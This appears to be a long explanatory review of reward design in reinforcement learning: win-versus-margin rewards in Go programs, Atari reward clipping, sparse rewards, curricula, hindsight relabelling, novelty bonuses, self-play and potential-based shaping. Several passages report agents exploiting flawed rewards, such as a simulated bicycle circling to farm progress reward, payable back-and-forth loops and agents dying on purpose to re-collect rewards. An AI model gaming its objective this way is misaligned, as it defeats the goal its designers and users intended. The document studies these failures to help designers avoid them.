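| about 2000 | 98.5% |
| about 2500 | 92.5% |
| about 3000 | 48.0% |
| about 3500 | 15.5% |

After the first 200,000 training games, Leela Zero Score stayed about 1,500 Elo points behind SAI at the same stage of training. By the Elo formula, the best Leela Zero Score network would beat the best SAI network about once in 5,600 games, but this extrapolates across a very large gap, and those games were never played.

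One program trained on points learned to play real Go but stopped improving early. I am wary of concluding much more from a single run on a small board.

SAI and Leela Zero Score also differed in more than the reward. SAI trained with many different values of komi, started about a third of its games from intermediate positions, and in its main run promoted every new network without a test match. Leela Zero Score used one komi and had test matches, which a network could fail if it gained points without winning more games. Network size is an unlikely explanation, because Leela Zero Score ended up with the larger network.

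The scale of the reward may also have caused trouble. Pasqualini and colleagues divided the score by 81, the number of intersections on the board, to fit it into Leela Zero's existing search code. Turning a narrow loss into a narrow win usually changes the score by two points, or 0.025 on that scale, whereas a reward of +1 or −1 would change by 2, about 80 times as much. The search also gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried. If that bonus was still sized for win rates, it could easily have outweighed a difference of a point or two.

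Two arguments suggest that a score target would do badly even without these problems. The more convincing one, from Morandin and colleagues' 7×7 paper, is that the search averages its results, so a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. The other is that a single point can change the winner and so make training unstable. This is hard to follow, since a one-point error barely affects a score target but can reverse a win-or-loss one.

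### Adjusted komi and SAI

Programmers have also looked for ways to make a program account for points while still playing to win. The simplest, often called dynamic komi, is to adjust komi inside the program. If the program is 10 points behind, it adds 10 points to its own score and looks for moves that would win from there. Kierulf used this in SmartGo. The program plays sensible moves, stays close in score, and may recover if the opponent makes a mistake. A program that is ahead can do the reverse, subtracting points from its own score so that it looks for moves that win by more.

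Kierulf thought this would work badly for AlphaGo, whose value network had learned to recognise who was winning but not by how much. SAI's network instead estimates the chance of winning for every possible bonus at once, using an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

P(win with x bonus points) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the expected difference in points on the board, and β is the network's confidence in that difference. Real komi is part of x.

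Each training game shows only who won at one value of komi, which isn't enough to determine both α and β. SAI therefore sometimes took a position from a game, changed komi so that the position looked even, and played on from there. The network still learned only from wins and losses, but its training games now included lopsided positions in which a single point could decide the result.

Two settings between 0 and 1, λ and μ, control how greedy SAI is for points. At 0 it uses the real komi, and at 1 it uses the imaginary komi that would make the current position even. If the settings differ, the search averages the chance of winning over all values in between. Suppose SAI is 10 points ahead, β is 1, and it compares a move that keeps the whole lead with one that reduces it to 7:

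| λ and μ | Keeps a 10-point lead | Leaves a 7-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 99.995% | 99.91% |
| 1 and 0 | 93% | 70% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 5% |

The greedier settings make the lost points visible to the search. To measure the cost, Morandin and colleagues took three strong networks and changed only these settings. The networks played against normal copies of themselves and against a much weaker network that was still better than a strong amateur. Averaged over both colours, they did as follows:

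| λ and μ | Wins against itself | Wins against weaker network | Average winning margin as White against weaker network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 97% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 42% | 96% | 12.3 |
| 1 and 0 | 34% | 93% | 16.6 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 26% | 78% | 28.9 |
| 1 and 1 | 22% | 71% | 31.2 |

This is better evidence than Leela Zero Score that playing for points reduces wins, because the networks are the same in every row. The reduction is much larger against an equal opponent than against a weak one. The experiment only changed the goal during play, so it didn't test the effect of training on points. But the group noticed that high settings during self-play seemed to harm training, and mostly kept μ at 0 and λ at 0 or 0.1.

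Much of the drop in win rate came from positions where SAI was behind, because treating a losing position as even removes the incentive to take the risks needed to win. Morandin and colleagues also tested a version that became greedy only when its estimated chance of winning was above 50%. With λ at 1 and μ at 0, this version won 45% of games against itself instead of 34%, and its average winning margin as White still rose from 8.9 points to 18.7.

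Pretending can help against a weaker opponent who is likely to make mistakes. With a severe handicap, two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of games against the weaker one. Setting λ to 0.5 raised their win rates to 12% and 22.5%, but made no noticeable difference for the third network. Setting λ to 1 brought no further gain. When SAI played a professional and a top amateur, the group set both λ and μ to 0 because winning was their priority.

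### KataGo's mixed utility

KataGo combines winning with points, as mentioned earlier, and Wu gives the exact formula. If x is the final score difference, the utility is

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The sign is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The arctan term is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at x₀ and flattens on both sides. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the score its network currently predicts. The width of the board is b, and c sets the weight on points. Wu started with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

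Suppose KataGo is 10 points ahead on a 19×19 board, with c at 0.5, and can choose between these options:

| Option | Average change in points | Utility from winning | Utility from points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead as it is | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gain 2 points for certain | +2 | 1 | 0.033 | 1.033 |
| 5% chance of gaining 40, otherwise no change | +2 | 1 | 0.018 | 1.018 |
| Even chance of gaining 40 or losing 15 | +12.5 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.073 |

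The certain gain of two points and the 5% chance of 40 are worth the same number of points on average, but the certain gain gives almost twice as much utility from points. This is because the utility curve flattens, so 40 points are worth only about 11 times as much as two. A program that maximised its average score would choose the last option, which KataGo rates far below the others because it loses half the time.

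Re-centring keeps small gains worthwhile when the score is lopsided. If x₀ stayed at zero, a program 50 points ahead would get only about 0.004 for two more points, an eighth of what it gets with re-centring. Re-centring also keeps small gains worthwhile when KataGo is far behind, which discourages pointless threats that lose points.

The points matter even when winning chances differ. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so two certain points are worth about 1.7 percentage points of winning chance. KataGo should also turn down some long shots that a pure win-maximiser would take. Suppose it is certain to lose by 10 points unless it tries an attack that ends in either a 5-point win or a 50-point loss. A pure win-maximiser would attack however small the chance of success, but with these settings KataGo would need a chance of about 14%.

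Wu added the points term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps, not to make it stronger. His experiments removed other parts of the program one at a time but not this one, so they don't show whether it makes KataGo win less often. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, a strong program from Facebook, in all three of their 400-game matches, so a program can give some weight to points and still play very strongly.

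Besides predicting the winner, KataGo's network also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. In runs of about two days, training without these extra predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu argues that losing a game doesn't by itself show which part of the board the network misjudged, while the ownership of each point does. A designer can therefore use the margin to help an agent learn without making the margin its goal.

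### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Atari video games present the opposite problem. The score is the goal, but the designer may want to discard its size. DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of these games from the screen, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This clipping let the same training settings work in games with very different scoring scales, but it also meant that DQN maximised the number of times it gained points minus the number of times it lost them, rather than its total score.

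In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points, while a ghost is worth between 200 and 1,600 during the short periods when the player can eat it. With clipping, both are worth 1. In 2016, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues removed the clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It tracks the mean and spread of the values the network is learning to predict, and rescales them to keep them in a manageable range. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the existing predictions, converted back to points, stay the same. DeepMind found that an agent trained with clipping ate pellets and ignored the ghosts, while an agent trained with Pop-Art chased the ghosts and scored more.

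Pop-Art separates the size of the learning signal from the agent's goal. Leela Zero Score changed both when it replaced wins with points divided by 81, so some of its weakness may have come from the change in scale. Retraining it with rescaled scores, and a search adjusted to match, would help show how much.

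## How does an agent learn when wins are rare?

An agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing from the reward until it wins, and an untrained agent may rarely win. If it wins one episode in 1,000 on average, the chance of seeing no win in 1,000 episodes is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the chance of seeing none in 3,000 is about 5%.

### The arithmetic of rare wins

If an agent never wins, the reward gives it no information about which actions are better. Each episode updates the policy in proportion to the return minus the expected return, so if both are always 0, every update is zero. Scoring each loss as −1 instead of 0 doesn't help. Each loss would then make the actions the agent took less likely, but these updates cancel on average because the average of ∇ log π(a | s) over the policy's own actions is zero.

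Language models have the same problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a question the model never answers correctly contributes no gradient under four common training methods. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model that solves puzzles by generating videos receives a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. Its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

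More stable training doesn't create wins. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model being trained to fix bugs in real software. Stabilising the training stopped the model from getting worse, but only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and it gained no new ability to fix bugs. Each attempt also involved about ten commands, and a single reward at the end of the attempt couldn't show which commands mattered.

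Rare wins produce large updates that make the gradient noisy, which is a separate effect from risk-taking. If the agent correctly expects to win one episode in 1,000, a win has a weight of 0.999 and a loss −0.001, so one win counts as much as 999 losses. A batch of 1,000 episodes contains one win on average, but 37% of batches contain none and 26% contain two or more. Measuring the win rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 episodes, compared with 100 if the agent wins half the time.

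Luck also affects which strategy the agent learns first. Suppose a racing agent tries to overtake equally often on the left and the right, and wins 1 in 1,000 attempts on the left and 2 in 1,000 on the right. One time in three, its first win comes on the left, the worse side. If that win raises the chance of going left to 73%, the next win has a 58% chance of coming on the left too. On average, the updates still shift the agent towards the right, because a win on the less-used side changes the policy more. But an agent that has drifted far enough to the left will hardly ever try the right again.

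Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The average score from five training runs was very different from the average of a later ten with the same settings. They think this is probably because a few early choices, such as whether to leave the first room by the left or the right, largely determine the results, though a change in their code may have contributed.

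### Randomness in the policy

The mildest remedy leaves the reward for winning unchanged and makes the agent's choices more random. Designers can add a small entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions, or add noise to the actions and reduce it over time. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to rotate a crystal until its X-ray pattern shows that it is aligned, reducing the standard deviation of the action noise from 1.0 to 0.1 over the first 100,000 steps.

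An agent that acts at random mostly finds wins that are a few steps away. If winning takes ten correct choices between two options, it wins one episode in 1,024, and if winning takes twenty, it wins about one in a million. According to Burda and colleagues, a random agent in Montezuma's Revenge finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

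Random exploration during training leads the agent into dangerous actions as readily as safe ones, so the agent learns to allow for its own random moves. Suppose an agent walks ten steps along a cliff edge, moves at random on 10% of steps, and goes over the edge on a quarter of those. It falls on 22% of walks, so a longer route away from the edge may win more often. An agent that learns the longer route will still take it if the designer removes the randomness after training, even though the short route is then safe.

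Too little randomness also causes problems when several agents learn at once. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) trained agents to find paths across a shared grid and inferred intermediate rewards from which episodes had gone better. When the agents explored little, they fell into repetitive cycles, which the inferred rewards reinforced. More exploration made learning steadier.

### Easier starting points

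A designer can also keep the reward unchanged and let the agent practise where wins are common. In the task with ten choices, an agent that starts one choice from the end wins half the time. Once it has learned that choice, it can start two choices from the end and again win about half the time. Collecting 100 wins at each of the ten stages takes about 2,000 episodes, whereas collecting 100 wins from the beginning takes about 102,400. This assumes that 100 wins are enough to master a stage and that the agent doesn't forget earlier ones.

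Oppliger and colleagues began training with crystals turned at most 15 degrees from the target. Whenever the success rate over 3,000 episodes passed 90%, they widened the range by another 15 degrees, up to 90 degrees. For the less symmetrical crystals, agents trained this way needed fewer moves to reach the target. But the researchers also rewarded every reduction in the angle, which they found worked faster and more reliably than a sparse reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show what easier starts would achieve alone.

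Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, rewarded a small language model only for correct answers. They gave it a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten and asked for the path from the centre to a given tip. The model never found the path, so it never earned a reward, and ordinary training did not improve it.

Three methods designed for rare rewards also failed. Two of them score each step of an answer by how much it changes the chance of success, which they estimate by completing the answer several times. If every completion fails, every step scores zero. For one of these methods, Prakash and Buvanesh generated the completions with stronger models that could solve the task 65% or 85% of the time. The steps then often had non-zero scores, but the model being trained still failed and often filled its answers with repeated words or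 characters. The third method aims for at least one success among several attempts. All the methods worked on a much smaller graph that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

Adding an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of length five, solved the problem with no change to the training method. Other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of length five, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. With five branches of length two, it learned a simple lookup instead of learning to backtrack. In both cases it solved only the easy half of the training set.

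Easier starts keep the agent away from many of the dangers of the full task early in training, and they add no reward for unusual behaviour. But the agent's later behaviour depends on what it practised. In a contest, a head start makes wins common but also puts the agent mostly in positions where caution is right, so it gets little practice at the gambles it needs when it is behind.

Without easier starts, an agent that is penalized for failure may stop trying. If a win earns 1 and comes once in 1,000 attempts, and half of all attempts end in a crash with a penalty of 0.01, the average reward per attempt is −0.004, so the agent does better by staying still and earning 0. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) reports simulations in which some learners settled near zero instead of reaching the target, an outcome the paper calls quitting.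 The difficulty schedule affected how often this happened.

### Treating failures as successes

Suppose a robot has to push a block to one spot but pushes it to another. Hindsight experience replay stores the attempt as a success at reaching the second spot. According to *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021), this requires a policy that takes the goal as an input. The first relabelled goals are ones that random behaviour can reach, and later ones tend to be closer to the goals the designer cares about. The method suits contests less well, because a lost race can't easily be relabelled as a win against the same rival.

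Relabelling can make an agent underestimate danger. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the method is unbiased when an action always has the same result, but not when chance affects the result. In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) attribute the bias to survivorship. If a robot tries 100 times to cross a patch of ground that stops it 75% of the time, about 25 attempts get through. The method can only relabel an attempt with a place the robot reached, so every relabelled goal beyond the patch comes from one of those successful attempts, which makes the crossing look much safer than it is.

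In a grid world with a patch like this, the relabelling agent took the short, dangerous route, while an agent trained without relabelling took the long, safe one and succeeded more often. In a driving simulation, the relabelling agent ran red lights. In another test, the agent learned to choose, every time, an action that threw the robot to a random place and froze it there for the rest of the episode.

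Unlike a trailing player, who may gamble knowing the exact odds, this agent takes risks because its estimate of the odds is wrong. It learned that error in training, so the error persists afterward.

Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by giving less weight to a relabelled experience when a lucky outcome made its goal easier to reach. They also train on goals chosen without regard to what the robot achieved. With the correction, the car waited at red lights. In a simulation with a 50% chance of wind, a ball-throwing robot hit its target 75% of the time instead of 55%. A real wheeled robot reached 6 of 10 goals instead of 4, but ten goals are too few to measure the benefit precisely. The correction needs about 2.5 times as many neural network evaluations per update.

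### Bonuses for novelty

A novelty bonus changes the signal most, because it rewards the agent for something other than winning. At each step, the agent receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus for reaching an unfamiliar state. A simple bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to that state. If a win is worth 1 and the agent wins once in 1,000 attempts, its average reward from winning is 0.001 per attempt, and the bonus for a single state stays above that until the millionth visit. Early in training, the agent therefore mainly learns to find new states.

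Counting visits doesn't work when almost every screen of a game is slightly different. Burda and colleagues used two neural networks instead. One has random parameters that never change, and the other learns to predict the first network's output on screens the agent has seen. Its predictions are worse on unfamiliar screens, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus for exploring.

Some earlier methods rewarded agents for errors in predicting the next screen, which attracts them to anything random, such as a television showing static. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded this way ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous move at random, so the agent could never predict which room it would end up in.

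Burda and colleagues compared average scores with and without their bonus:

| Game | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Agents that received only the bonus, and no reward for points, still found more than half the rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The bonus didn't help much with long-term plans, though. To finish that level, the agent needs to save two of its four keys for the last two doors, but it usually used them on doors that brought a reward sooner.

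The bonus can also draw an agent toward danger. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations continue to earn a bonus because they are hard to get into and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

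How the designer treats death also affects exploration. If the novelty return stops at "game over", an agent that dies loses everything new it might still have found, which can make it too cautious to try a difficult jump towards a secret room. Burda and colleagues let the novelty return continue into the next game, so that an agent that dies loses only the time it spends replaying familiar parts. Agents trained this way explored more rooms. The researchers still stopped the return from points at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again.

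Switching off the bonus at the end of training doesn't change the policy. An agent that has learned to jump over skulls will keep jumping over them until further training on the real reward teaches it to stop.

### Equal opponents

Self-play makes wins more common by having the agent play against itself. Even a beginner then wins about half its games, provided that every game has a winner. The variance of a win-or-loss return is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. It peaks at 0.25 when the agent wins half its games and is only about 0.001 when it wins 1 in 1,000.

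*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) uses p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, to choose training questions for language models, and calls it "learnability". To see why this quantity matters, suppose one parameter θ controls the chance of winning, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a small increase in θ raises the win rate about 250 times as much when p is 1/2 as when p is 1/1,000.

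Real networks have many parameters, and *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) cautions that its variance argument doesn't prove that learning is fastest at a success rate of exactly 50%. Still, a 50% target worked best in its experiments.

An agent can win half the time and still learn little. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted success rate near 50% may average over a mix of very easy and very hard questions, which provide little signal. Similarly, in self-play, if the car that starts in front always wins, two equal agents can each win half their races and learn nothing from the results.

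The signal also disappears when every game is a draw, as happens once both sides play tic-tac-toe well enough (*GameSmith*, 2026). Wins can also be rare early in training, when neither side is good enough to get one. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle, race past each other and take penalty kicks, with 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a loss. A body that can't walk will almost never kick a ball past a defender, so they began with dense rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and faded them out over the first 10–15% of training.

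*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) reports a similar result for a strategy game about building cities. Agents trained on wins and losses from the start won about 0% of their games. Agents trained only on dense rewards won about 50%, and agents moved in stages from dense rewards to a win-or-loss reward won more than 90%.

When Bansal and colleagues used self-play to train each agent against its opponent's latest version, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked much better. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

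Training an agent against older versions of itself isn't always better, however. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a card-playing agent trained against its current self won 4 to 6 percentage points more often than one trained against earlier versions. The paper suggests that the variety of older opponents might help in longer training.

In self-play, an agent with an equal opponent spends time both ahead and behind, so it can learn when a risky move is worth taking, even though self-play doesn't directly reward novelty or risk. An agent that always beats weak opponents rarely practises playing from behind.

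### Racing drones

Pasumarti and colleagues tested how much a rival adds to a drone's learning. Besides rewarding wins, their sparse reward includes a bonus for passing gates and a penalty for crashes. A drone that loses every race is still rewarded for each gate it passes, so it can learn to fly the course before it learns to win.

They compared four training set-ups. Two drones trained alone, one with a dense reward for progress towards the next gate and one with the sparse reward. The other two set-ups trained drones against a rival, one with the progress reward plus a reward for competing and the other with the sparse competitive reward. Each solo drone then attempted 50 three-lap runs on each track:

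| Track | Progress reward: lap time | Runs completed | Sparse reward: lap time | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | no full lap | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Complex with obstacles | no full lap | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

The progress reward produced faster drones on clear tracks and useless ones among obstacles, because it discourages detours.

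In simulation, drones trained with the sparse competitive reward won 91% of races on average against the other three types. That average includes tracks with obstacles, where the solo progress drone couldn't finish a lap. But the competitive drones also beat it on tracks without obstacles, winning all 50 races on the figure-eight and 42 of 50 on the complex track. Their win rate on the figure-eight fell to 62% against the solo sparse drone and 66% against the drone trained with a rival and the progress reward, often because the opponent hit them or flew erratically.

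The comparison with the solo sparse drone is the most informative because only the presence of a rival differed. On the complex track with obstacles, the competitive drones raced successfully, while the solo drone never completed a run. With the progress reward, adding a rival didn't help, and drones trained against one often lost to drones trained alone. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the two dense rewards were hard to balance.

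After its rival crashed, the competitive drone reduced its average speed from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second and its speed at the final gate from 8.3 to 5.4, as well as lowering its top speed. A drone rewarded only for winning should also slow down, since it could now lose only by crashing. The crash penalty also encourages slowing down, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Pasumarti and colleagues then flew the drones in the real world, racing each pair three times. On the complex track, the competitive drone won two races against the solo progress drone and drew the third after a collision. It was also the only type to complete the figure-eight with obstacles. On the clear figure-eight, it beat the solo progress drone head to head, but their average win rates against all opponents were equal. The competitive drone drew all three races against the drone trained with a rival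 and the progress reward, which flew badly outside the simulator and lost to all the other drones. In two of those draws, the competitive drone had a clear lead when it crashed, apparently because its rival behaved unlike any it had met in training.

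## Does reward shaping change only the speed of learning, or the strategy too?

Designers can also reward progress towards the goal to help an agent that rarely wins. This is the most common kind of reward shaping, and it can teach the wrong strategy. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. Like the boat that circled for points, the agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each lap that took it closer to the goal, without finishing the ride.

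In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Their theorem covers only the best policy, so shaping can still affect what an agent does before it has learned that policy.

### A loop that pays

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, reduces the bicycle's problem to four positions in a row with a goal after the last. Each move between positions earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move forward from one position to the next. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 in total. With no discounting and no time limit, the agent can earn more by repeating this than by reaching the goal.

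The remedy is to subtract 3 for every move back. A move back then has a reward of −4, and a round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

Discounting can hide the fault, so a designer could test the faulty bonus at one discount factor, find nothing wrong, and run into trouble at another. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and heading straight for the goal about 103, so the best policy is still to finish. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501, which is more than heading straight for the goal.

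### Why the added rewards cancel

Ng and colleagues' method attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. It might be minus the distance to the goal, or an estimate of the chance of winning. For a move from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted total of these additions is

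[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. The total is therefore

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence this term, because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays optimal and nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

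Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, with no discounting, and the potential is 0 at the start of a game, 0.3 after a good opening and 0.6 once the agent is well ahead. The agent earns 0.3 each time the potential rises and loses 0.6 at the end, when the potential returns to 0. Its reward on the last step is therefore 0.4 for a win and −0.6 for a loss, and its total for the game is still 1 or 0.

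Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to know something about that game to be sure. Hand-weighted rewards for events in games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

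The guarantee also requires that the shaping reward be added to an original reward. The progress reward for Pasumarti and colleagues' racing drones did penalize retreating from a gate, but it replaced a reward for winning instead of adding to one. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that those drones should fly as if they were rewarded for winning.

### What this means for risk

The shaping rewards cancel in every episode, not just on average. If every episode starts in the same state, shaping therefore shifts the whole distribution of returns by −Φ(s₀) without changing its shape. The variance and interquartile range stay the same, and CVaR shifts by the same constant for every policy. An agent that maximises CVaR, or the average minus a penalty for variance, will therefore rank its policies the same way with or without shaping.

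So a designer can't use potential-based shaping to make the best policy bolder or more cautious. The trailing agent from the earlier example wins 15.9% of games by playing safe and 30.9% by gambling, and the expected return from gambling stays 0.15 higher whatever potential the designer chooses.

Some risk measures do change. If the agent maximises the chance of a return above 0.5, the designer has to move that threshold by −Φ(s₀) as well. Varying the starting state causes a less obvious problem. Suppose half of all races start on an easy track with potential 0 and half on a hard track with potential −5, and a win is worth 1. After shaping, the easy track returns 0 or 1 and the hard track returns 5 or 6. The worst 5% of results now all come from the easy track, so CVaR at 5% no longer depends on how the agent drives on the hard track. If the agent loses at least a tenth of its races on the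 easy track, CVaR is 0.

### Where the episode ends

The proof needs a potential of zero in the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for the worthless ending and 100 + 10γ for the other, so it should prefer the worthless ending whenever γ is above about 0.1.

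In a contest, the same oversight can turn shaping into a reward for margin. Suppose the potential is 0.1 times the current lead in points, and the designer leaves it in place when the game ends. With no discounting, the agent then receives 0.1 per point of final margin, plus a constant, on top of the reward for winning. The trailing agent's safe play averages −5 points and its gamble −8, so, ignoring the constant, the safe play is worth 0.159 − 0.5 = −0.341 and the gamble 0.309 − 0.8 = −0.491. The agent now plays safe and wins about half as often as it would by gambling. Any weight above 0.05 per point makes it choose the safe play.

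Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose using a language model's estimates of progress as the potential, so that bad estimates could slow learning but not change the best policy. In a three-state environment, they tested four potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the reward, and the best policy never changed. But their figures imply that they did not set the final state's potential to zero. If they had, a constant potential of 1 would have lowered the best policy's value from 0.9 to −0.1, rather than to the 0.71 they report. Without that correction, a potential of −20 in the final state alone would have made it better never to finish.

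Grześ points out that a time limit also ends an episode, so the potential has to be zero in whatever state the agent is in when time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

### Several agents

When several agents learn at once, there may be no single best policy to preserve, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. The equivalent guarantee is that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria. They also proved that other forms of shaping can change the equilibria in some games. Each player can have a different potential, as long as it is zero in terminal states. The designer of a two-car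 race could therefore use potential-based shaping to guide one car by its speed and the other by its track position. The cars' rewards would no longer sum to zero, but the equilibria would stay the same.

Shaping can also change the strategy if the potential at the end of an episode isn't reset to zero. Grześ uses a game in which two agents share the same reward. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which earns 9, and a risky branch, where both agents must then pick the same action. If they match they earn 10, and if they don't they lose 10. In equilibrium, either the first agent takes the safe branch or the two agents match. Now suppose the mismatched ending has a potential of 25 that isn't reset, and all other potentials are zero. With no discounting, a mismatch is worth 15, and deliberately failing to coordinate becomes an equilibrium.

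Even when the designer handles terminal states correctly, a game can have several equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will learn. Shaping can steer them towards the equilibrium worth 9 or the one worth 10.

### A different starting guess

Q-learning is a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping such an agent has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to its starting estimates and leaving the reward alone. The error that drives each update is the same either way:

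r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
= r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The first line is the shaped agent's error, and the second is the error of an unshaped agent whose estimates are higher by Φ. Adding Φ(s) raises the estimates for all actions in a state by the same amount. Both agents therefore choose the same way under any rule that depends only on the differences between those estimates, as the most common rules do.

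A potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy. The best action then earns 0 on average and every other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. In a win-or-loss game without discounting, this potential is the chance of winning with best play, which a designer would rarely know. Wiewiora notes that if the initial guesses are too low, the time needed to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

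Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this equivalence may not hold for neural networks. Updating a network changes its estimates for many states at once, whereas a table can store a separate estimate for each state.

### Falling into lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured what shaping does during learning. They ran 160 training runs, ten per condition, and preregistered their main comparisons. Their agent crosses a 9×9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, seeing only a 7×7 or 5×5 patch at a time. In one task, a line of lava with a single opening blocks the way, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. In the other, a wall replaces the lava. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, depending on speed. The agent learns by PPO, a widely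 used policy-gradient method.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials, each −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance to the goal and the other the shortest path round the obstacles. They also tried a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance, with no charge for increasing it. In the lava task, the agents did as follows:

| Added reward | Final success, 7×7 view | Early lava deaths, 7×7 view | Final success, 5×5 view | Early lava deaths, 5×5 view |
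|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% | 71% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% | 71% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% | 89% | 43.0% |
| Bonus with no charge for retreat | 0% | 7.7% | not tested | not tested |

Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

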